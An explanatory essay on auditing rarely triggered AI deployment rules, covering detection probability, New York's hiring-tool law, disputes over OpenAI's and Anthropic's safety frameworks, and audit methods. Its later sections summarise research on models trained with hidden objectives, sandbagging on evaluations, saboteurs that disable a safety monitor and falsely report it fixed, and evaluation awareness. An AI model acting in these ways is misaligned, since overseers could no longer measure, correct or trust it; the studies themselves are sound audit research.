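# Auditing AI deployment rules that rarely apply and uses of AI models that are not disclosed

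## Why some AI rules are hard to audit

An artificial intelligence (AI) deployment rule specifies who may use an AI model, for what, and with which safeguards. Such rules appear in company safety policies, statutes, and contracts between buyers and sellers. Auditing a rule means using evidence to check whether people follow it. Much of this work resembles auditing accounts or computer security and uses methods from those fields. Auditing becomes difficult when a rule applies to only a few events among millions, or when a breach leaves nothing an outsider could see.

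An AI company might keep one version of its model without the usual refusals on computer hacking, so that security firms can use it to test their own defences. A safety officer must approve each run of that version in advance and log the approval with a name and a time. This rule is invented, but it has a basis in practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers may give only certain customers access to systems with fewer guardrails, and may keep some dangerous systems for internal deployment, which means use inside the company that built the model, whether or not it ever releases the model.

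The approval rule has a trigger (the circumstance that makes it apply, here a run on the unguarded version), a required action (the officer's approval before the run starts) and a record (the log entry). A run that meets the trigger is a covered event, and a covered event without the required action is a violation. The action and the record need separate names because either can exist without the other. An officer may approve a run by phone and forget to log it, or may approve a run the day after it started and leave a log entry that looks much like the rest.

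Auditors of company accounts are familiar with log entries that someone forgot to make. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, notes that a payment without evidence of the required approval may still have been properly authorised. The standard also says that sampling generally does not suit a control that leaves no documentary evidence. A duty merely to "consider" a risk before launch leaves no such evidence unless someone has to write the consideration down.

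### What an audit tests

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified auditor examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and uses that evidence to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts the AI developer's own staff as possible auditors, along with outsiders whom the developer selects or pays and independent outsiders, such as a public body. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes the credibility problem of internal audits partly to companies rarely telling outsiders the results.

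An auditor seldom reads everything. The usual course is to draw a sample from a population, the full set of records open to selection, in which every record should have some chance of being in the sample. Where the auditor cannot check a point, the audited company may offer an attestation, a formal statement that something is true which the auditor has not verified. (Accountants also use the word for the auditor's own examination, which is close to the opposite sense.)

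An audit can check whether a rule would work if people followed it, or whether people did follow it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, make this distinction for safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies commit to keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. An adequacy review examines whether the framework is good enough for the risks, and a compliance review examines whether the company follows it. Accountants draw a similar line in SOC 2 reports, which cover the controls of companies that handle other people's data. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit*, a control is suitably designed if it would achieve its purpose when staff operate it as intended, while operating effectiveness concerns whether staff actually applied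 it. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) examines only the design of controls at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

An auditor testing the design of the approval rule might check whether the officer knows enough about hacking to refuse a bad request and whether the software lets a run start without approval. A company could pass this test even if nobody follows the rule.

### Rare triggers, hidden breaches, undeclared uses

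Homewood and colleagues argue that outside reviews are needed because the people who carry out a safety framework know whether they follow it, and hardly anyone else does. Those who don't know include customers and governments, but also the company's own senior management, its board and many of its employees. With an everyday rule, an auditor can close much of this information gap by reading a fair number of records. Three separate difficulties make this harder with AI rules.

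When a rule rarely applies, the auditor has few or no cases to test. Some companies tie their strictest safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, and a year may pass without any of their models reaching one. A random sample of the company's activity helps little, since nearly every record will concern an event to which the rule did not apply.

When a breach is hidden, the rule did apply, and someone inside the company may well know that nobody acted on it. An unapproved run returns the same output as an approved one, so the customer notices nothing. Outsiders can't make up for this by testing the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier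 in development than the final version that outside evaluators usually got to test. Apollo does embedded evaluation itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing does not depend on that. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That is an allegation, and the public has no way to check the number.

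An undisclosed use of a model is one that the user or developer has not declared to those entitled or expected to know about it. For example, a contractor might promise a client that its staff will write a report, then have a model write it. A developer might use an unreleased model in its own research and leave it off the list it owes a regulator. Both uses may leave plenty of records, but not in the set the auditor receives. The PCAOB addresses the same problem in bookkeeping, where auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find sales that a firm shipped but never booked, the auditor starts from the shipping documents and looks for the matching entries. This is a completeness test, which checks a population against an independent source to see whether anything is missing.

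Because of these difficulties, an audit report that contains no violations can have several explanations. For the approval rule, the report could cover a month in which the officer approved every run or one in which nobody used the unguarded version. It could also cover a month with five unapproved runs, if the auditor drew the sample from the approval log, which contains only approvals. To find the violations, the auditor would have to check the list of runs.

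Accountants have standard wording for reporting that a rule never applied. In its SOC 2 report for the year to 30 September 2025, the software company minware (2025) claimed that its controls had operated effectively, and stated separately that the controls for one criterion "did not operate" because the circumstances that called for them had not occurred. This distinguishes following a rule from never having had to apply it, but the statement is the company's own, so its reliability depends on how well minware knows what happened on its premises.

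When nobody could have seen a breach, the figure to ask for is the audit's detection probability, the chance that it finds at least one violation if violations exist. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has broken its rule, a clean report from an audit with a 95% detection probability should lower that to about 5%. With a detection probability of 2%, a clean report should lower it only to about 49%.

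### Five steps from event to report

An audit can be this weak even when most of its parts are in fair order. Before a violation reaches the readers of an audit report, a person or a system has to record it. The record has to fall within the auditor's population, and the auditor has to draw it into the sample. A reviewer then has to recognise it as a violation, and somebody has to report it. The chance that all of this happens is the product of five chances. With illustrative values, which come from no company's data:

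0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.0227, or about 2.3%

The table follows 1,000 violations through the same steps, once for an auditor who reads a 5% sample and once for an auditor who reads every record in the population.

| Step | Chance | Violations left, 5% sample | Violations left, every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or system records the violation | 0.9 | 900 | 900 |
| The record is in the auditor's population | 0.8 | 720 | 720 |
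| The auditor samples the record | 0.05 or 1 | 36 | 720 |
| A reviewer recognises the violation | 0.7 | 25 | 504 |
| Somebody reports it | 0.9 | 23 | 454 |

Reading everything catches twenty times as many violations, but still only about 45% of them. Perfect reviewers and complete candour would raise that share to at most 72%, because the auditor never has access to 280 of the 1,000 violations.

Losses at the recording step come partly from poor record-keeping. Verma and colleagues list incomplete documentation and the lack of effective logging among the main organisational obstacles to AI auditing. Losses can also come from gaps in automated monitoring. A monitor typically flags records that may show a violation, so activity that no monitor covers gets no flag. According to Apollo Research, testing the model alone cannot establish what a company's monitors cover.

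The population, meaning the set of records an audit covers, depends on the auditor's access. Since late 2026 some AI companies have taken in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If two engineers agreed over Slack to skip an approval, their exchange would be outside the population.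 Brundage and colleagues try to grade such differences, among others, with their four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much an audit can establish.

Auditors can fail to recognize a problem even when they have the right document. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes that an auditor may examine every item and still miss a misstatement. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in faced a similar risk. As Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators rated the agents' judgement and reliability significantly below those of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

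The reporting step depends on what the auditor may publish. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow redactions. Under those terms, a finding based on a conversation with an employee needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the arrangement. That right lets an assessor that cannot report a finding at least tell readers what it was unable to examine.

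Each of the five factors is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.8 is the chance that a record is in the population given that the record exists, and the 0.7 is the chance of recognition given that the violation has come through every earlier step. Multiplying rates from five unrelated studies would therefore not give a meaningful result. People who conceal a violation make it less likely to enter the log and harder to spot if it does, so a recognition rate measured on careless slips will be too high for concealed violations. Changing one factor can also change another. If reading every record tired or hurried the reviewers enough to cut recognition from 0.7 to 0.4, the overall chance would be 26% instead of 45%.

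### A company with ten million runs a month

Suppose the company with the approval rule handles 10 million model runs a month. The rule covers the 200 runs on the unguarded version, and nobody approved 5 of them. The rule then covers one run in 50,000, and one run in 2 million violates it. Among the covered runs, however, one in 40 is a violation.

With a 2.3% chance of catching each violation, the audit reports about one every nine months, during which 45 occur. Most auditors would do worse, because 5% of all runs is half a million, far more than people can read. An auditor with a list of the 200 covered events could read them all, and would then have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the month's five violations, provided the chances of catching each are independent. If one script bypassed the log in all five, the auditor would catch either all of them or none, and the chance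 of catching any would stay at 45%.

An auditor who found all five unapproved runs might still not make a finding against the company. For tests of ordinary accounting controls, the PCAOB suggests that an auditor who wants a high degree of assurance might reasonably tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, "or possibly less". That tolerance works well enough for invoices, but it would allow five unapproved runs of a hacking model every month, because five in 200 is 2.5%.

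All of this depends on the list of 200, which somebody at the company has to compile. That is easy under the invented rule, because the model's version determines what belongs on the list. Real triggers can require more judgment. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal deployment, where the concern is models that circumvent oversight. An auditor cannot count the covered events until someone has decided which internal deployments are included.

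## Who decides that a rule applies

The person who decides whether a rule applies usually works for the company under audit. A company can therefore break a rule without visibly skipping any required action, by wrongly finding that the rule does not apply. Suppose the safety officer in the invented approval rule decides that a slightly modified copy of the unguarded model counts as a different model. Staff can then run the copy without approval, the list of covered events stays at 200, and an auditor who checks all 200 will not learn about the copy. The officer may be right, and most such decisions are probably honest, but a wrong one removes violations from the population before the auditor draws a sample.

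### New York's hiring law

The best evidence on this problem comes from New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which are machine-learning programs that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must get a yearly independent audit of whether the tool's results differ by race and gender, post the audit report online, and tell applicants about the tool.

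Whether the law applies is harder to determine than what it requires. It covers a program only if the program "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city defines this as relying on the program's output alone, giving that output more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use identical software and have different duties, because each decides how much its recruiters rely on the score. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision about whether its program is covered.

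Wright and colleagues tested how the law was working about five months after it took effect. According to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, 155 students in an undergraduate course at Cornell University searched 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so those figures don't establish mass disobedience. Assuming the law covered all 18 employers that posted reports, the compliance rate was 9% if it covered half of the 391, 23% if it covered a fifth, and 100% if it covered only those 18. Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many employers use such tools, so they could count employers that visibly complied but could not count violations. They use the term "null compliance" for cases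 where an investigator finds no sign of compliance but cannot call that a breach without knowing whether the rule applied.

If the students found no report or notice on an employer's website, the employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. It may also have sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows, or put its documents where the students did not look or could not find them. Some of these possibilities are lawful and others are violations, but they look much the same on the employer's website.

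The employers' discretion also affects what readers can learn from the published reports. Nearly all of them gave impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and under a US rule of thumb a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The tools may generally select groups at similar rates, but an employer with a low ratio also has a strong reason to decide that the law does not cover it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing an audit with a low ratio could help someone bring such a case.

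Employers keep some discretion even after they accept that the law covers them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they may leave some historical data, such as particular periods, out of an audit as long as they disclose the choice.

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City reviewers had examined 32 companies and found one compliance issue, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. These counts come second-hand from AI Audits USA, a website about AI audits.

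If all 17 were real violations, the city's reviewers recognised at most 6% of them, compared with the 70% assumed in the first section's table. The true rate could be higher, because these were only potential violations and some may depend on the same question of whether the law applied. Even if only half were real, the city missed most of them.

Complaints were unlikely to make up the difference, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool that nobody has told them about. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the city at the time of their study. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt's post for a consulting firm that carries out these bias audits. The city's own agencies have similar discretion. A separate state audit found that the city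 relies on them to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

### A dispute over OpenAI's wording

New York's employers interpret a rule that somebody else wrote, but AI companies often write the rules they interpret. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

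The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether a model has reached a level, but it is not bound by the scores. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and may act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

These arrangements led to a public dispute in February 2026 over whether a rule applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this level required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a model needs the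 safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI judged that this model lacked that autonomy, but conceded that the rule's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

The Midas Project has the stronger reading of the text. In the framework's table of cyber risks, the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column that explains the danger. The safeguards called for in the next column include protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove its claim about autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already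 topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI could instead have argued that the rule applied and that the company had met it, because the framework accepts a model's lack of autonomy as evidence that the misalignment risk is low enough. It would then have had to write a Safeguards Report setting out the evidence and the remaining risk, which is not required when the company finds that the rule does not apply.

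The argument matters legally because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Violations could bring fines in the millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### The Critical level

If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical standard, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before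 any of its models reached that level. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* remarked that the company had not yet worked out its response.

The first test of this rule came with a model called Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow down development, which is much milder than "halt".

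On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models the company intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs and some Astra training continued. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

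Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from 1 September, the company could say that it already had the required safeguards and no halt was due. If it applied from 6 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, development should have stopped until the company had specified its Critical safeguards, but some of it continued. OpenAI could answer that the controls it announced on 7 August were that specification, in which case the halt lasted less than a day.

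The framework gives OpenAI some support here. When a model appears likely to cross a threshold, the company has to start work on safeguards, and the framework does not mention a halt at that point. But this also lets the company postpone the stricter duty by taking longer to reach a firm conclusion. The two-week pause does not settle the matter either, because *Path to Astra* describes it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part.

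Outsiders could check the dates of the announcements, the definition of the threshold and a few results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built an internal test from 20 more recent flaws, but outsiders cannot verify those results. They also could not see the Safety Advisory Group's record of its decision, a list of the training runs that continued, or a Critical standard for judging the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by mid-August. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, mentions a finished revision.

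OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing a finding that delayed its own product and that outsiders would have struggled to establish. It is less clear that anyone could have forced it to do so. OpenAI now names a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as the one California law requires. It describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the duty to halt is one of those practices, the state may have no power to enforce it.

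### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic changed its most demanding rule before it ever had to apply it. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor wrote in its headline that the change was made "to avoid slowing development", and the newsletter Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*.

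The usual defence of such a condition is that a company that stops alone lets rivals who may be less careful take the lead. OpenAI's framework contains a milder form of this idea. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, OpenAI publicly admits the change, and it stays more protective than the rival.

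The main objection is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt a company most, which is when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic's condition releases it from the promise in that situation. The condition also makes the rule harder to audit. An assessor inside Anthropic could check whether its safeguards were adequate, but could not determine the size of its lead from the company's records, because the lead depends on models that other companies have not released.

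In August, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic said its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The old pledge never applied, so there is no past decision to test that claim against.

### Making the decision checkable

One remedy is to write triggers as facts that an outsider could observe. Local Law 144 would leave employers much less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them if it covered any software that scores applicants, regardless of how much weight recruiters gave the score. It would then also require audits of many tools that hardly influence hiring decisions. Employers could still avoid the rule by having the software write a summary of each applicant instead of a score.

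A test result is the nearest thing to an observable fact about an AI model. OpenAI already sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and it could make them binding. Such a rule would need frequent revision, as ExploitBench suggests, and it would apply to some models that do well on the test but aren't especially dangerous. A company could also avoid triggering the rule by testing half-heartedly or choosing an easy test.

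The model itself may interfere with the measurement. In experiments that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. The framework calls for tests that overcome underperformance or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do, but these measures help only if someone suspects the model is underperforming.

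Where judgement is unavoidable, the company can keep a dated record of each decision that a rule does not apply. The record would name the person who decided, the facts they relied on and the condition the case did not meet. An auditor could then sample these cases as well as those where the rule was applied, and decide some of them again without knowing the original answer. In New York, a short declaration from every employer stating whether it uses a hiring tool and, if the law does not cover that use, why not, would distinguish between most of the possible reasons for a missing report. It would also create paperwork for thousands of employers with nothing to report.

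Under its framework, OpenAI documents the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary. But the framework covers only deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, and it does not require a team to write a note when it concludes that a deployment has no such chance.

People can defeat records of these decisions by pasting the same paragraph into every entry or by writing entries after the fact. Backdating becomes difficult if the company sends an outsider a hash of each entry on the day it is written. A hash is a short code computed from the entry, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the entry. Evasion is harder to detect when people never ask whether a rule applies, because that produces no entry. Only a completeness test can expose this, for instance by comparing the records with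 an independent list of models or training runs.

A second decision-maker can correct a bad judgement, as the gap between the Comptroller's 17 findings and the city's one suggests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a weak second decision-maker because the company's leadership appoints it and can overrule it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest a team that reports directly to the board and has access to internal information. The team could review both release decisions and the power to override them. They rate such reviews of governance as cheaper, less disruptive and slower to go out of date than testing the models.

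Even so, a second decision takes time in an industry where, by the figure they cite, a major model appears about every 110 days. It also spreads sensitive information. An in-house team limits that exposure but is less independent than an outside firm, and Gomez and colleagues note that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies still run by their founders. Management can also get the answer it wants by choosing a friendly reviewer or asking a narrow question. If OpenAI had asked a reviewer only whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, the reviewer would not have considered whether autonomy mattered to the rule. It would help if the board or a regulator chose the reviewer and the reviewer could rewrite the question.

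Companies could also give notice when they change a rule. This takes little effort, and outsiders can do some of it. ConductAtlas (2026), which keeps dated and hashed copies of company policy pages, recorded on 19 August that newer posts had replaced the 2025 Preparedness Framework among the main resources on OpenAI's safety page. OpenAI (2026) publishes a dated list of changes to Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, and could do the same for its rules.

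Notice alone does not stop a company from rewriting a rule just before it would apply. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as letting companies change their plans as needed, provided they do not violate or lie about them. A stricter version would keep the old text in force for any model already in training when the company announces the change. But it would also delay fixes to bad rules, arguably including a duty to halt with no standard for resuming.

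A company can also change what a rule means without changing its text. OpenAI set out its narrower reading of the misalignment safeguards in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex, when the model was already being released to customers. A notice requirement would have to cover new interpretations as well as new wording, and companies would have to give notice before the release that depends on them.

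## Testing a rule by creating its rare conditions

A second reviewer can only re-examine cases that have come up, and a rarely triggered rule may have none. Rather than wait, an auditor can deliberately create the conditions that trigger the rule, or conditions that look like them, and observe what happens. The method depends on whether the rule binds the company's staff or the model.

### Walkthroughs, drills and planted cases

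A walkthrough takes the least effort of any test of the invented approval rule. The auditor picks one past run, or makes one up if there are none, and follows it from the customer's request to the log entry. Each person involved shows the auditor what they do and what they would do if the officer were on holiday. In an hour, the auditor can find out whether a procedure exists, whether staff can describe it, and whether the software starts the run even if nobody has ticked the approval box. But a walkthrough covers only one case, with an auditor in the room, so it is weak evidence about the other 199 runs that month.

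In a drill, staff act out their response to an event they know is invented. Drills suit rules with few or no past cases, such as OpenAI's duty to halt development at the Critical level. The auditor might write a scenario in which test results arrive on a Friday evening and show that a model in training can break into well-defended systems. The people who would receive such news then work through the scenario while the auditor times them. Someone has to decide whether the model has met the threshold, and someone with the authority to stop the training run has to be reachable. A drill can show that a company is able to follow its rule, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would choose to, because the company loses nothing by stopping an imaginary training run.

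A planted case is a fabricated covered event that goes through the real process without the knowledge of the people who handle it. For the approval rule, it could work like this:

1. The auditor gets permission from someone senior to the people under test, such as a board committee, and tells as few others as possible.
2. The auditor writes down what the case is and what the rule requires, and leaves a dated copy with an outsider so that nobody can dispute the right answer later.
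3. A helper starts an unapproved run against a dummy target, where it can do no damage.
4. The auditor checks whether the log records the run, whether the run turns up in the records the company hands over, whether a reviewer recognises it as a violation, and whether anyone reports it.
5. The auditor tells everyone involved, cancels any consequences (a notice to a regulator, for instance) and removes the case from the company's statistics.

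Because the auditor knows the truth about every planted case, they can see where the process went wrong. If reviewers recognise 14 of 20 planted violations, the auditor has a rough estimate of the recognition rate, which the table in the first section assumed to be 70%. Planted cases can also test whether officers correctly decide when a rule applies. For example, the helper could ask to run a slightly modified copy of the unguarded model, and the auditor could see whether the officer treats it as covered.

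Unannounced tests with invented cases work only where many people handle many cases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges the company's own models, and its members know which models are in training, so nobody could fool them with an imaginary one. Auditors can therefore test some of the highest-stakes rules only through walkthroughs and announced drills.

### Simulated situations for models

Other rules concern what the model does. For example, a company may promise that its model will not switch off the software that monitors it. Testers can't responsibly wait for this to happen with a real monitor, so they build a fake setting that gives the model the opportunity. Typically a second model plays the user and invents the replies of any program that the tested model calls. In Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, a tester describes a scenario and the second model improvises it. If the tested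 model refuses or remarks that this looks like a test, the second model can go back a few steps and try another approach.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used an improved version of Petri at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether the model worked alone. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm.

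Souly and colleagues caution that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of escaping notice. Their clean result, like a clean audit report, is strong evidence only if the test was likely to detect any sabotage that was present. Researchers measure that likelihood by planting bad behaviour themselves and counting how often the test catches it.

### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

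In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. AI companies often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers used invented documents to teach Claude that reward models make 52 particular mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had picked up a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

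To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the reward-model mistakes and list more than 90% of them. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and all three succeeded. One needed a single researcher for 90 minutes, and the others needed 10 and 31 hours of researchers' time. The fourth team could only send the model messages, much as a customer could. It spent more than 70 hours and identified less than 15% of the behaviours.

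That gap is large, but the game probably exaggerates it. About one in 10,000 of the training documents described the mistakes, and finding those documents largely solved the puzzle. The training data may contain no such description of a real flaw. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison of the four teams. The game also included no model without a hidden flaw, so it could not show how often a team would wrongly report one.

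Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to do the auditing. One agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Another held hundreds of open-ended conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A third had an easier job, because Anthropic specified which behaviour to look for, and it distinguished altered models from unaltered ones in 88% of runs.

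According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, both the third agent and the open-ended agent had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and with hard-to-provoke ones, such as writing code that only pretends to solve a problem. These planted behaviours are equivalent to rarely triggered violations, so the 70% figure is probably too high for the rules this section covers.

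*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger trial, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. For the models hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22.2%. The agent could submit ten guesses per run and one correct guess counted as success, so a run with nine wrong guesses could still succeed.

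One of the 14 behaviours had a narrow trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. An agent that only chatted with the model rarely discovered this, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the agent a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and with that clue the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This is a rare case of an auditor learning the trigger from the model being audited, and the method presumably works only if training has left traces of the trigger in the model.

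False alarms were the main problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three honest ones distracting habits such as switching languages. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them further. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Training a model on one correct answer did bring out the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Few companies would design honest models to look like sandbaggers, so auditors elsewhere might do better. Taylor and colleagues say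 that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates.

Anthropic's January 2026 test comes closest to a real company audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. They did not train the saboteurs to conceal anything. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the fault as fixed. The auditor, Sam Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours and about 2,100 test conversations that an automated agent had produced and scored. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

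Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations were nearly always right, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into averages and an overall report. All five models misbehaved in various erratic ways, which obscured the sabotage. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. An auditor looking for rare violations should probably do the same, because five bad runs among ten million would barely change an average.

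The test favoured detection because the saboteurs made no effort to hide and also did damage in work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to notice. But the harmless models behaved worse than the ones Anthropic sells, which made his task harder. The experiment supports the claim in the paper's title about an overt saboteur, but Treutlein and colleagues say that one whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

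### When a model recognises the test

The main objection to all these methods is that people and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Staff who know a drill is coming can reread the manual. A model's ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness, and it has been increasing.

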